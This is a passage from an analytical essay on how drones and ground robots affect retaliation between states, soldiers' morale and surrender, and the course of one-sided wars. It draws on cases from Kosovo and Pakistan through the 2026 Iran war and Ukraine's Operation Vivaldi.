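Russia's flights into NATO airspace in 2025 show how differently governments treat drones and crewed aircraft. On the night of 9 September, about 20 Russian drones entered Poland, and Polish and Dutch jets shot some of them down. Poland asked for formal consultations with its allies, and NATO sent more aircraft to its eastern border. No NATO country attacked Russia in response, and Russia did not retaliate for its lost drones. Ten days later, Russian jets entered Estonian airspace and NATO did not fire on them. Estonia also asked for consultations.

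NATO acted as the CNAS game would lead one to expect. Russia's calm is weaker evidence for restraint, because many of the drones it was launching at the time were cheap decoys that it never expected to recover. Lin-Greenberg's theory is about how a government reacts to losing something it wanted back. Shooting down a machine that was going to crash anyway takes almost nothing from its owner, so the owner has no urge to retaliate that it would need to restrain.

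India and Pakistan fought for four days in May 2025, after gunmen killed 26 people in Indian-controlled Kashmir. On 7 May India bombed sites in Pakistan, and Pakistan shot down Indian jets. The next day India sent loitering munitions against Pakistani air defences. India then accused Pakistan of sending 300 to 400 drones towards 36 places in one night, while Pakistan said it had shot down 77 Indian drones. On 10 May each country attacked the other's air bases with missiles, and they agreed to a ceasefire that afternoon.

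Neither government seems to have cared much about the drones it lost, but the fighting still grew because each side was responding to what the other had attacked. Drones gave both governments an option between shelling the border and firing missiles at air bases, and after about two days they moved on to the missiles. Without drones, they might have fired the missiles sooner, or the fighting might have ended after the first exchange. This case is not enough to tell which.

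### The Iran war in 2026

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. A ceasefire followed in April, but both sides kept breaking it. Ceder (2026), in *US launches ‘self-defense’ strikes against Iran amid ongoing ceasefire*, reports that on 25 May American forces struck missile sites and boats that they said were trying to lay mines. Over the next month, Iran hit a drone, a helicopter and a cargo ship, so we can compare how the United States responded to each.

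| What Iran attacked | Harm to people | What the United States struck |
|---|---|---|
| MQ-1 drone, late May | None | Air defences, a drone control station and two attack drones |
| Apache helicopter, 8 June | Two crew, both rescued | Air defences, drone control stations and radar sites |
| Cargo ship, 25 June | No reported injuries | Missile and drone sites and coastal radars |

The first row is the clearest evidence against restraint. An MQ-1 is the type of drone in Lin-Greenberg's scenario, and this time the United States did strike. CENTCOM's *U.S. Defends, Disables Threats in Response to Iranian Aggression* (2026), a statement from the American military command for the Middle East, lists the shootdown among the Iranian actions that prompted the U.S. attack. It also describes the targets as threats to passing ships, so the lost drone may have been only part of the reason.

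The American response to the downing of the helicopter was similar to the response to the drone. CENTCOM called it proportional, according to Brennan's *Iran live updates* (2026), and the lists of targets are nearly the same. The main difference was in how leaders talked about it. CENTCOM announced the response to the drone in a short press release, while Trump said of the helicopter that the United States "must, of necessity, respond" (Axios, *U.S. and Iran exchange strikes after helicopter downing*, 2026). Iran fired missiles and drones within hours of the American strikes, and air defences intercepted nearly all of them.

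The strikes over the drone did not end the fighting either. On 2 June, American forces shot down three attack drones heading for civilian ships, and Iran launched missiles at Kuwait and Bahrain, according to CENTCOM's *U.S., Partner Forces Defend Against Aggressive Iranian Behavior* (2026). CENTCOM reported another exchange in early June, in which Iran fired seven more missiles at the two countries a few hours after American forces shot down four of its drones. American forces had also struck Iranian radar sites, so the missiles may have been a reply to those strikes rather than to the loss of the drones.

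This evidence weakens the theory less than it might seem to, because Lin-Greenberg's claim is about crises short of war, and these two countries had been at war three months earlier. American commanders already had target lists, aircraft in range and a president who had approved strikes five days before, so attacking another radar site was a much smaller step than it would have been in 2019. No American died in any of the three attacks, so they do not show how much harder the United States would have hit back if a crew had been killed. They do suggest that once governments are trading strikes regularly, losing a drone can be enough to set off the next strike.

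The helicopter incident also shows how drones can cause the kind of loss governments find hardest to ignore. According to Axios, investigators found that an Iranian drone had hit the Apache but did not establish whether Iran had intended it. In a crowded strait, a drone can hit a crewed aircraft that nobody was aiming at, and the crew's government may strike back before it knows what happened.

Machines may also make crewed losses less dangerous. An uncrewed boat picked up the two Apache crew members, and Scripps News' *F-16 goes down over Strait of Hormuz* (2026) reports that another helped to rescue an American pilot in early December. Trump said the pilot was fine but that it was unclear what had happened to the plane. Crews rescued before the enemy reaches them avoid the fate of Gary Powers, who was taken prisoner in 1960. The survey of officers suggests that rescue would not remove all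 the pressure to retaliate, but rescue does prevent the long crisis that a captive can cause.

### When losses pile up

Lin-Greenberg expects restraint to weaken as a state loses more drones, especially if the losses make it hard to keep operating, because retaliation can protect the remaining drones. Suppose a government counts the loss of each drone as 1 and the risk of escalation from bombing a missile battery as 5. It will leave the battery alone if it expects to lose two more drones to it, but will bomb it if it expects to lose ten. A mild response to the first shootdown therefore doesn't reliably predict the response to the tenth. This would also explain why the American strikes in May and June targeted air defences and control stations, even though the drone teams in the wargames had seen no need to weaken the enemy's forces.

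ABC News' *Iran has shot down 30 US Reaper drones, US official says* (2026) puts US losses at about 30 Reapers between the start of the war and 8 July. At the $16 million the Air Force paid for each of the last ones it bought, those losses come to about $480 million. The manufacturer built 575 in total and closed the production line in 2025, so the Air Force cannot simply order more.

Losing Reapers does not seem to have driven American decisions about the war, however. When Trump signalled in July that the ceasefire was over, CENTCOM justified the new strikes by citing Iranian attacks on merchant ships and their civilian crews. Iran brought down at least two more MQ-1s in September. CBS News' *Iran downed at least 2 unmanned American aircraft in recent days* (2026) attributes this to officials who were not authorised to speak publicly. A dead or captured crew would have been much harder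 to keep out of official announcements.

A rich country can afford to keep losing drones for longer than most. Many smaller states would have lost their whole drone fleet to Iran's air defences, and would have had to stop flying, risk pilots or destroy the missile sites long before the thirtieth loss.

### When the drone kills

The games and most of the cases above concern governments that lost a drone. There is less reason to expect restraint from a government when a drone has killed its people.

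Between October 2023 and January 2024, militias backed by Iran attacked American troops in Iraq, Syria and Jordan more than 160 times with drones and rockets, and the United States responded with a few limited strikes. On 28 January a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan called Tower 22. Five days later American aircraft hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Israel responded similarly to the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen. In July 2024 a Houthi drone killed a man in Tel Aviv, and Israel bombed the Yemeni port of Hodeidah the next day. Israel's defence minister, Yoav Gallant, said the Houthis had attacked more than 200 times and that Israel had struck the first time they harmed an Israeli citizen.

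In both cases the attackers had used the same kinds of weapon for months, but this time they killed someone. Luck and air defences had prevented deaths in the earlier attacks, so the restraint could have ended on any day a single drone got through. Even after the deaths, the United States attacked the militias and avoided striking Iran itself, which suggests that it still feared a wider war.

However, a government may retaliate even when an attack kills nobody. The drone that hit the cargo ship on 25 June 2026 injured nobody, according to the British maritime agency quoted in *US strikes Iran in response to drone attack* (Binkley and Gambrell, 2026). Trump still called the attack a violation of the ceasefire, and the United States struck Iran the next day. These were the first American strikes since the two countries had agreed to extend the ceasefire a week earlier, according to CBS News'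 *U.S. strikes targets in Iran after Iranian drone attack on cargo ship* (2026). Ebrahim Azizi, who heads the Iranian parliament's national security commission, denied that attacking the ship broke the agreement and called it "ceasefire management". Iran may have thought that a drone attack without casualties was too mild to provoke a response. The American government was protecting a shipping route and an agreement it had just made, and it judged the attack by its target.

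## How soldiers behave when they fight machines

A government that decides to continue a war still needs soldiers who will hold their positions. Combat morale is soldiers' willingness to keep fighting when they are in danger. Machines might weaken it on the exposed side, because a soldier attacked by a drone can die without ever having anyone to shoot at. The two Russians who surrendered to robots in the Kharkiv region look like an example. To judge how much the robots contributed to the surrender, we need to know what normally keeps soldiers fighting and what makes them stop.

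### What keeps soldiers fighting

The sociologists Edward Shils and Morris Janowitz, who worked on Allied psychological warfare during the Second World War, gave the most influential explanation of why German units kept fighting when the war was plainly lost. In *Cohesion and Disintegration in the Wehrmacht in World War II* (1948), they drew on interviews with German prisoners and concluded that a soldier fought as long as his squad held together, fed him, and gave him friends and leaders he trusted. Most prisoners cared little about politics, although a minority of convinced Nazis helped hold units together. Deserters had often never fitted into their squads. Units fell apart when supplies failed, or when men lost touch with each other and began to think only about surviving.

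Omer Bartov's *Hitler's Army* (1991) disputes the view that German soldiers kept fighting because of bonds within their squads. On the Eastern Front, losses were so heavy that few squads lasted long enough to form such bonds, yet the survivors fought on. Bartov attributes this to belief in the Nazi cause and fear of punishment. The German army executed about 15,000 of its own soldiers in the Second World War, compared with 48 in the First. German prisoners also had good reason to play down their politics when Allied officers questioned them.

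Opposing soldiers can fight for quite different reasons. For *Why They Fight* (2003), Leonard Wong and colleagues interviewed American soldiers and Iraqi prisoners shortly after the invasion of Iraq. The Americans talked mostly about not letting their friends down, while the Iraqi conscripts talked about what the regime would do to them if they ran. An army that depends on fear may collapse quickly once its soldiers fear the enemy more than their own officers.

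Soldiers may also stay in position without fighting. In *Men Against Fire* (1947), the US Army historian S. L. A. Marshall claimed, citing interviews with about 400 companies soon after combat, that no more than 15 to 25% of American infantrymen fired their weapons in a typical engagement. People still quote the figure as evidence that most soldiers are reluctant to kill. But when Roger Spiller (1988) went through Marshall's papers, he found no sign that Marshall had collected the data, and an officer who had accompanied Marshall could not remember him asking who had fired. Robert Engen's *Canadians Under Fire* (2009) examined questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers completed about their battles in the Second World War. The officers did not report that their men failed to fire, and some complained that the men fired too much. Marshall's figure is therefore a poor basis for predicting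 that robots will beat infantry because infantry hesitate to shoot.

RAND's *Will to Fight* (2018), by Ben Connable and colleagues, combines the main explanations of why soldiers fight in a model with 29 factors. These include bonds within the unit, belief in the cause, trust in leaders, coercion, training, supplies, and soldiers' confidence that they can do their job. The model gives the factors no fixed weights, because their importance varies from one army to another. Combat simulations usually leave out the will to fight, and when the researchers added it, the results changed, sometimes dramatically.

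Drones can affect most of these factors at once. Groups of soldiers attract attacks, so soldiers spread out. Livingstone (2026), in *‘We don’t have infantry’*, reports that in some sectors no more than 12 Ukrainians were holding 5 to 10 kilometres of front, or about one soldier every 400 to 800 metres. Shils and Janowitz would expect soldiers so far apart to give up more easily. But these soldiers have radios, and drones bring them food, so they are less cut off than a German straggler was in 1945.

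### How one surrender leads to another

Holding a position makes sense for a soldier only if the people beside him hold too. Todd Lehmann and Yuri Zhukov build on this in *Until the Bitter End?* (2019), a study of battles in conventional wars between states from 1939 to 2011. They found that an army's soldiers were more likely to surrender if others in a similar position had recently done so, and that mass surrender was unlikely without a recent precedent. They argue that soldiers use earlier battles to guess what their comrades will do. Some of the pattern could have another cause, such as a food shortage that lasts from one battle to the next.

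Suppose a soldier has a 10% chance of surviving if he fights alone and an 80% chance if all his comrades fight too, and the chance rises evenly with the share who fight. If he has a 60% chance of surviving by surrendering, he will fight only if he expects more than about 71% of his comrades to fight. If he expects 80% to fight, he fights. If nothing changes in his own trench but he hears that a neighbouring company has surrendered and lowers his estimate to 60%, he surrenders.

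Now suppose that drones over the trench cut his chance of surviving there by a third.

| | Chance of surviving if everyone fights | Chance of surviving by surrendering | Share of comrades who must fight for him to fight |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drones | 80% | 60% | 71% |
| Drones over the trench | 53% | 60% | He surrenders whatever they do |
| Drones over the trench, and surrendering is also a third more dangerous | 53% | 40% | 71% |

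In the last row, the soldier is in more danger than he was without drones but no more likely to surrender. Surrendering could also become more dangerous, because his own side fires at anyone who tries it or because the drone's operator has no way to take prisoners. So machines that make a trench deadlier may produce few prisoners unless the soldiers in it can see a safe way to surrender.

### How long the fear of a new weapon lasts

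British tanks first attacked on the Somme in September 1916. Many of the 49 tanks never reached the starting line, but some German soldiers who had never seen one ran or surrendered. The German army then issued armour-piercing bullets and taught its gunners to fire directly at tanks. At Cambrai in November 1917, more than 400 tanks broke through the German line on the first day. The tanks did worst at the village of Flesquières, where the defending division had trained to fight them. The British lost 179 tanks that day, though most had broken down or got stuck. Ten days later the Germans counter-attacked and recovered much of the ground.

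More than 400 tanks led the attack at Amiens on 8 August 1918, and over 12,000 Germans surrendered. The tanks seem to have broken German morale, but they wore out quickly, and after four days only six were still fit to fight. German soldiers went on surrendering, more than 300,000 of them by November. In *Enduring the Great War* (2008), Alexander Watson argues that exhausted junior officers led many of these men into captivity, after failed offensives had convinced them that Germany could not win. The German infantry was also hungry and ill with influenza. Tanks had frightened individual soldiers in 1916, but whole units gave up only when the army was exhausted.

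One army's experience with tanks did not protect soldiers in another. On 13 May 1940, French artillerymen near Bulson, in the Ardennes, fled because they had heard that German tanks were coming, although none had yet crossed the river in front of them. Later in the war, the German and Soviet armies trained recruits by driving tanks over the trenches they were crouching in. The recruits learned that they could survive this and then attack the tank from behind.

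The V-1 flying bomb, which Germany launched against London from June 1944, was the first machine without a crew to frighten a whole city. Londoners listened for its engine to stop, which meant that the bomb would hit within seconds. Many people found it more sinister than an aircraft with a pilot. It killed about 6,000 people, and more than a million left London that summer. In July the British moved their anti-aircraft guns to the coast, with better radar and shells that exploded near their targets. On 28 August, by Churchill's account, the defences destroyed all but four of 94 approaching bombs. A few days later, Allied armies overran most of the launch sites. The fear did not make Britain more willing to negotiate. But the defences improved so fast that nobody can tell whether Londoners would otherwise have got used to the bombs. Londoners could also leave, which soldiers cannot do without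 deserting.

In February 1991 Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island, off Kuwait, became the first people known to have surrendered to a drone. The drone was an unarmed Pioneer that an American battleship used to see where its shells were landing. According to the Smithsonian's National Air and Space Museum, naval gunfire had just wrecked the island's trenches. When the soldiers heard the drone's small engine, they knew that more shells would follow, and they waved handkerchiefs, undershirts and bedsheets at its camera.

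More than 80,000 Iraqis surrendered during the 1991 Gulf War, after over five weeks of bombing, and some gave themselves up to journalists. In *Psychological Effects of U.S. Air Operations in Four Wars* (1996), a RAND study, Stephen Hosmer concluded that bombing caused mass surrenders when it was heavy and prolonged and ground forces arrived soon enough to exploit it. Most soldiers who wanted to surrender to an aircraft had no way to do so.

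### Living under drones in Ukraine

Unlike these earlier weapons, an FPV drone lets its operator follow one person and wait. In the BBC's *They escaped Ukraine's front lines. The sound of drones followed them*, Savur, a Ukrainian soldier who lost an arm to such a drone, says that a shell is audible for a few seconds, but a soldier can lie in a foxhole listening to a drone for hours. Serhii Andriichenko, chief psychiatrist at Kyiv's military hospital, says that most of his patients without physical wounds have mental injuries from being under drones, which he calls "droneophobia". Lawnmowers, scooters and air conditioners can set it off. Soldiers from earlier in the war came home afraid of forests, where much of the fighting had taken place, but Andriichenko says soldiers at the front now feel safest under dense trees.

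Andriichenko is also one of the doctors behind the most detailed clinical account, so the two sources are not independent. *Psychological Sequelae of Drone Attacks* (Bonvie, Matta and colleagues, 2025) describes one patient, a 28-year-old Ukrainian soldier. A drone dropped explosives on him, a second strike followed seconds later, and drones attacked him five more times before he lost consciousness. Drones also kept his comrades from moving him, so he waited 14 hours for evacuation. He lost both legs, and later watched a video of the attack on social media. He developed post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). After treatment at a specialised centre he no longer met the criteria for it, but he still had a marked fear of drones.

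The rest of the paper relies on what its Ukrainian doctors have seen in practice. Soldiers avoid headphones because they might not hear a drone, and some refuse to ride in military vehicles. They look at the sky so much that they may step on mines. The doctors say that anxiety may fade in people who operate drones or get used to hearing them, but that many experienced soldiers are always on guard, even hundreds of miles from the front.

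Military Health System's *Beyond the battlefield* (2025) reports a conference talk by Oleh Berezyuk, who directs psychological care at a hospital in Lviv. Berezyuk said that 70% of patients reported signs of burnout, 38% had PTSD and 11% had suicidal thoughts. The report does not give the number of patients, explain how the hospital chose or assessed them, or include figures for patients injured by other weapons.

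These figures are rates among patients, not among all soldiers. Suppose 1,000 soldiers face drones and 50 of them go to hospital. If 38% of the patients have PTSD, that is 19 people, or 1.9% of the soldiers if none of the others have it. The share would be far higher if many of the others had PTSD but never saw a doctor.

The figures also cannot be used to show that drones do more psychological harm than artillery. Edgar Jones and Simon Wessely (2001) compared British battles across several wars and found that psychiatric casualties rose and fell with the number of killed and wounded. Roman Kostenko, a Ukrainian member of parliament, told the New York Times in 2025 that drones caused about 70% of casualties on both sides. If he is right, most psychiatric patients would probably blame drones even if an hour under a drone were no worse than an hour under shellfire. Bonvie and colleagues rate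 the psychological impact of drones, ground assaults, missiles and chemical weapons all as high. A fair test would compare soldiers who had spent similar amounts of time under each weapon and whose units had lost similar numbers of people.

There is clearer evidence that the sound changes what soldiers do. Nazar Bokhii, who commanded a small Ukrainian drone unit, told the BBC that his pilots would hover near a Russian in a strong shelter until he ran into the open, where he was easier to hit. Bokhii said people under such pressure need to do something to calm themselves. The soldier's fear doesn't lead him to surrender, but it makes him more likely to die. This is one commander's account, but it describes a tactic his unit relied on.

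Others freeze. Amy Adler, a psychologist at the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research, told the conference that freezing is a normal reaction to such stress and that drones will probably make it more common. Her institute and the Israeli army developed a short drill called iCOVER for a soldier whose teammate has frozen. The soldier tells the teammate what has happened, what is happening and what will happen next, and then asks for one simple action. Like the training against tanks, the drill teaches soldiers that they can still do something.

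### Desertion and refusal

More Ukrainian soldiers are leaving their units, as one would expect if drones were breaking their will to fight. According to Al Jazeera, the authorities registered about 176,000 cases of absence without leave and 25,000 of desertion between September 2024 and September 2025. Under Ukrainian law, desertion means leaving with no intention of returning. Livingstone reports that by February 2026 many frontline units were at 50 to 60% of their intended strength, and some at 30%.

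These figures don't show that drones drove the soldiers away. For example, the Ukrainian journalist Yurii Butusov reported that about 1,700 soldiers left Ukraine's 155th Mechanised Brigade, which trained partly in France, before it fired a shot. They had not yet faced Russian drones, though they may well have been afraid of them. Other soldiers leave because their service has no end date, they distrust a commander, or they want to join a different unit, sometimes a drone unit. Some of them later return.

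Desertion also leads armies to use more machines. Livingstone describes an army replacing infantry with drones, ground robots and minefields because it has too few people. The brigades with the most machines may therefore be the ones that had already lost the most soldiers, in which case a simple comparison between brigades would make machines look worse for morale than they are.

Russia publishes less data. The news outlet Mediazona counted 20,538 criminal cases for refusing to serve that reached Russian military courts between the September 2022 mobilisation and May 2025. Of these, 18,159 were for absence without leave, 1,369 for disobeying orders and 1,010 for desertion. Russian commanders can also punish a man themselves or send him straight back to the front, and neither appears in court records. Coercion may also keep some Russians in place who would otherwise have left. For these reasons,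 the gap between the two countries does not measure their soldiers' morale.

### Surrendering to a machine

In late 2022, Ukraine began to solve the problem that Hosmer saw with aircraft, which cannot take prisoners. Its army published instructions for Russian soldiers on how to surrender to a drone. A soldier could arrange a meeting place beforehand, and a small drone would lead him to Ukrainian troops. In May 2023, near Bakhmut, a Russian soldier named Ruslan Anitin surrendered without arranging it first. The Wall Street Journal reported that drones had been dropping explosives into his trench and that he gestured to one of them for mercy. The operators dropped a note telling him to follow the drone, and he crossed to the Ukrainian lines while Russian shells fell around him.

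Anitin was alone, and the people trying to kill him could see him well enough to change their minds. Sparing a soldier this way requires a human operator who is watching, a working camera and enough time. An FPV drone in its last seconds of flight offers none of these, and neither do some ground robots. *New Vivaldi tactic* (Mukhina, 2026) describes robots with two grenade launchers each that attack Russian positions and then explode inside the shelters. Soldiers who believe that a robot is there only to explode have no reason to try to surrender to it.

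The two Russians in the Kharkiv region had a few moments' warning, and someone watching through a camera could read their cardboard sign. A much larger surrender, involving the same Ukrainian brigade, followed a year later.

### Operation Vivaldi

Operation Vivaldi was a counter-offensive by Ukraine's Third Army Corps near the town of Lyman, in the north of the Donetsk region. *Ukraine Counterattacked Under A Blanket Of Air Power* (Axe, 2026) dates it from March to October 2026. The corps kept it secret until 15 September and reported the end of the fourth phase on 14 October. It is uncertain how much territory the corps recovered. The corps says 277 square kilometres, while Axe gives about 88 (34 square miles). According to EconoTimes' *Ukraine Commander Says Robots Handled About 80% of Frontline Logistics* (2026), Reuters could not verify the Ukrainian accounts of the fighting, although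 independent analysts had recorded changes in territory.

Ukrainian forces used machines in several new ways. Heavy drones landed ground robots behind the Russian front, a tactic that UNITED24 Media's *Operation Vivaldi Had a Secret Weapon* calls "Griffin". The corps' commander, Andrii Biletskyi, says that some of these robots carried heavy guns and landed more than 10 kilometres behind the Russian lines, where they attacked from an unexpected direction. Crews steered the robots from command posts. *Operation Vivaldi, First-hand Insights* (Revishvili, 2026) reports that Ukrainian forces also filled old Soviet armoured carriers with explosives and drove them by remote control into Russian strongpoints.

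The corps said that it had captured more than 250 Russians in the third phase, which Biletskyi announced on 28 September. CNN's *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) describes a video of dozens of them walking in single file through a forest, which CNN could not verify. However, prominent Russian military bloggers demanded answers from their leaders about the command failures and supply shortages behind the surrenders, which suggests that the capture was real.

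Headlines focused on the robots, but the corps' chief of staff, Petro Horbatenko, gave other reasons for the surrenders in NV's *Over 250 Russian troops captured after units surrounded without food or water* (2026). He said that Ukrainian forces had completely surrounded the Russians, whose commanders had left them without food or water. He added that many had been drinking their own urine and that units had shot at each other over a can of meat. The prisoners in the video say that they ate bark and grass and "didn't want to die in vain". Prisoners under guard may say what their captors want to hear, but the Ukrainians would have had good reason to publicise surrenders caused by fear of robots, and neither Horbatenko nor the prisoners mention such fear in these accounts.

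The timing also suggests that encirclement mattered more than the robots. The Ukrainian president's office counted 250 prisoners over the first three phases, and the corps counted more than 250 in the third alone, so Ukrainian forces took nearly all of them in the phase when they surrounded whole units. Ukraine announced few prisoners from the first two phases, although the corps estimated about 3,000 Russian losses in them. The corps's drones had been carrying robots into battle since at least July. If seeing a robot were enough to make soldiers surrender, more should have done so earlier.

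Russian soldiers have also surrendered in large groups where nobody reported any robots. In August 2024, Ukraine's security service captured 102 Russians in an underground complex in the Kursk region that was well stocked with ammunition and supplies, according to the Japan Times (2024). The Kyiv Independent reports that Ukraine's 225th Assault Regiment captured 64 Russians who had slipped into villages in the Zaporizhzhia region. Two Ukrainian paratroopers took 14 prisoners in an assault on a trench (Forces News, *Two Ukrainian paras capture 14 Russian troops in grenade assault on trench*).

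| Where Russians surrendered | Prisoners | Robots | Condition of the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kursk region, 2024 | 102 | None reported | Underground, with ample supplies |
| Kharkiv region, 2025 | 2 | Ground robots and drones | Survivors of explosions, after two earlier assaults |
| Zaporizhzhia region | 64 | None reported | Small groups behind Ukrainian lines |
| Trench attacked by two paratroopers | 14 | None reported | Under grenade attack |
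| Operation Vivaldi, 2026 | More than 250 | Ground robots, drones and remote-controlled carriers | Surrounded, hungry and exhausted |

These cases all made the news, so they can't be used to estimate how often each kind of attack fails. But they show that mass surrenders can happen without robots. The only one of these attacks carried out almost entirely by robots produced two prisoners.

The robots may still have helped considerably to surround the Russians. Ukrainian forces cut the Russian supply routes, and armed robots behind the front would have made it dangerous to reopen them. Other things helped too. Axe reports that crewed Ukrainian aircraft bombed the area behind the front for months before the ground attack. Biletskyi credits a deception that drew the Russian reserves towards the wrong place. People also had to go forward to collect and guard the prisoners, as the video shows.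 In Hosmer's terms, the machines helped to isolate and exhaust the Russians, and soldiers then arrived in time for the defenders to surrender.

Horbatenko adds that whole units, including their officers, surrendered on their commanders' orders. Such an order solves the problem that Lehmann and Zhukov describe, because nobody has to guess what the others will do. These surrenders also resemble those in Watson's account of 1918. The Russian command had delayed the Russian units' surrender by telling the soldiers that they were safely in the rear and that the vehicles they could hear were Russian. Horbatenko says that there would have been even more prisoners if Russian forces had not tried to kill their own men when they saw them surrendering. Drones make that easier, because a commander can use them to see who is leaving a trench.

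If Lehmann and Zhukov are right, Russian units near Lyman should surrender more readily in the months after Vivaldi, at least where soldiers hear about it. An increase on parts of the front without robots would suggest that the precedent caused it, while an increase only where the robots went would be better evidence that the machines did. Christopher Tuck of King's College London told Reuters that the operation was a local success, not a decisive change in the war, according to EconoTimes.

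### The soldiers on the side with the machines

Machines also affect the people they are meant to protect. Ukraine's ground robots carried out 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, about a thousand a day, according to *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (Farrell, 2026). Most were supply runs through an area where FPV drones have made ordinary vehicles nearly unusable. A battalion commander fighting with the Third Army Corps estimated in November that robots handled about 80% of the corps' frontline logistics.

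The mission count is an imperfect measure of danger avoided. Units earn points for the successful missions they log and can spend them on equipment, so they have a reason to report as many as possible. Some robots also delivered supplies that no soldier would otherwise have carried, so those trips didn't replace a soldier's trip.

Those supplies probably do a lot for morale. Shils and Janowitz found that squads fell apart when food stopped coming, and the prisoners near Lyman had reached that point. Robots that collect the wounded also give soldiers some reason to believe they will not lie in the open for 14 hours. However, robots have made it easier to supply a position than to relieve the people in it. Soldiers who would otherwise have had to withdraw may have to stay weeks longer because robots bring them food.

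Drone operators face a different kind of strain. Wayne Chappelle and colleagues (2014) surveyed about 1,100 US Air Force drone operators and found that 4.3% had symptoms severe enough to suggest PTSD. Jean Otto and Bryant Webber (2013) compared the medical records of American drone pilots with those of pilots who flew in aircraft, and found similar rates of mental health problems after adjusting for differences such as age and earlier deployments. Distance therefore doesn't seem to protect operators entirely from the psychological effects of war, but watching people die on a screen doesn't seem to harm them more than flying over the target would.

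These American crews worked at bases that nobody was attacking. Pavlo, a Ukrainian FPV pilot who spoke to the BBC, spent more than a year at the front while Russian drones targeted his unit, and now panics at the sound of bees. Bokhii was about five kilometres from the line of contact when his unit hit a Russian mortar 22 kilometres away. He ran out of his dugout to celebrate without listening first, and lost both hands and his left eye in a Russian drone strike. Russian operators face the same danger. During Vivaldi, the Third Army Corps said that Russia had withdrawn Rubikon, its unit that specialises in killing drone crews, from the sector after heavy losses.

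## How long one-sided wars last and how they end

A surrender decides who holds a trench, but a war ends only when a government or an armed group stops fighting. Zegart expects the exposed side to give in, while Gartzke expects that side, if determined, to attack civilians and outlast the attacker. Four wars provide a rough test of these predictions.

| War | Deaths on the safer side | Deaths on the exposed side | Length | Outcome |
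|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kosovo, 1999 | No NATO combat deaths | About 750, of whom some 450 were civilians | 78 days | Serbia withdrew from Kosovo |
| American drone strikes in Pakistan, 2004–2018 | No drone crews, but seven Americans at a CIA base | About 2,400 to 3,700 | 14 years | No settlement |
| Nagorno-Karabakh, 2020 | About 2,900 Azerbaijani soldiers | About 3,800 Armenian soldiers | 44 days | Armenia gave up most of the disputed land |
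| Ukraine, since February 2022 | 125,000 to 150,000 Ukrainian soldiers by June 2026 | 400,000 to 450,000 Russian soldiers by June 2026 | More than four and a half years so far | Talks without a ceasefire |

The wars are ranked by how freely one side could strike from the air without being struck the same way. Ukraine would rank above Nagorno-Karabakh by deaths alone, but it ranks lower because both armies in Ukraine have large drone fleets and kill each other's soldiers every day.

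The counts differ in quality. The Humanitarian Law Center, a human rights group in Belgrade, listed the people killed in the Kosovo bombing by name. The think tank New America compiled the Pakistani figures from press reports, which often disagree about how many of the dead were civilians. Azerbaijan and Armenia published their own military losses. The Ukrainian and Russian figures are estimates from *Russian Blood and Treasure* (July 2026), a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington.

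### Kosovo, 1999

NATO bombed Yugoslavia, which by then consisted of Serbia and Montenegro, to stop Serbian forces from attacking the Albanian majority in Kosovo. Nearly all the bombers had crews, but they usually flew above 15,000 feet, out of reach of most Serbian guns and shoulder-fired missiles. Serbia shot down two American jets, and rescuers recovered both pilots. The only Americans who died in the operation were two helicopter pilots who crashed while training in Albania.

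At first NATO looked weakly committed. President Clinton said on the first night that he did not intend to send troops to fight in Kosovo. Many allied leaders expected Serbia to yield within days, and the Yugoslav president, Slobodan Milošević, seems to have expected the alliance to split. The alliance held together and increased its force from fewer than 400 aircraft to about 1,000. With almost no losses, NATO could keep going as long as its members agreed to, which is what Zegart would predict.

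On 3 June Milošević accepted terms that the Finnish president and a Russian envoy had brought to Belgrade. Serbian forces left Kosovo, and a force of up to 50,000 under NATO command moved in. Holding out through 78 days of bombing got him a better deal than the one he had rejected beforehand, though he lost the province in practice. The United Nations took charge of Kosovo, NATO troops had no right to enter the rest of Yugoslavia, and the new terms dropped a promise to consult the people of Kosovo about their future after three years.

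Researchers disagree about why Milošević conceded. Stephen Hosmer argued in *The Conflict Over Kosovo* (2001) that he feared much heavier bombing of the power stations and bridges that kept his country running and him in office. Daniel Byman and Matthew Waxman argued in 2000 that the air campaign alone could not explain the concession, because Russia had also stopped supporting him, Kosovo Albanian guerrillas were attacking on the ground, and NATO had begun to discuss an invasion. Andrew Stigler replied in 2002 that the invasion threat was too vague to have mattered much. Stigler's account would make the case strong evidence that a government can coerce another without risking its own soldiers, while Byman and Waxman's would limit that conclusion to coercing a government that has just lost its main ally.

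Serbian forces also behaved partly as Gartzke predicts. Unable to hurt NATO, they drove about 850,000 Albanians out of Kosovo during the bombing and killed thousands. But they had already displaced hundreds of thousands of people in 1998, before NATO attacked, so the bombing cannot be the only cause. The expulsions made it harder for NATO to stop, because the refugees were the people it had gone to war to protect. In terms of the endurance example, Serbia increased the value NATO placed on its aim far more than it increased NATO's losses.

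Flying at high altitude made pilots safer but put civilians at greater risk. On 14 April, pilots mistook a column of refugees near Gjakova for a military convoy from that height and bombed it, killing about 70 people. If Ord is right that drones have a better view of their targets, a modern campaign of this kind would probably not have to kill as many civilians as the Kosovo campaign did.

### Pakistan, 2004–2018

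The American drone campaign in Pakistan comes closest to the war Gartzke imagines. The United States had no ground forces openly fighting in the tribal areas along the Afghan border, and the militants there could not shoot back at the drones' crews. They did reach people close to the campaign once, in December 2009, when a Jordanian doctor whom the CIA believed to be its informant blew himself up at the agency's base in Khost, Afghanistan, and killed seven Americans. The Pakistani Taliban called it revenge for a drone strike that had killed their leader, Baitullah Mehsud.

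Several research teams have measured how the strikes affected militant violence, and their results seem to contradict each other. Johnston and Sarbahi's *The Impact of US Drone Strikes on Terrorism in Pakistan* covers each of the seven tribal districts week by week from 2007 to 2011. Strikes had followed a rise in violence, so a simple comparison would make drones look harmful. They therefore treated the exact week of a strike as close to random, because it depended on clouds, drone availability and even the work schedules of the officials who had to approve it. Districts averaged 0.88 militant attacks a week overall and 0.68 in weeks with a strike. Attacks on tribal elders, whom militants often suspected of informing, also fell. They found no effect beyond the week of the strike.

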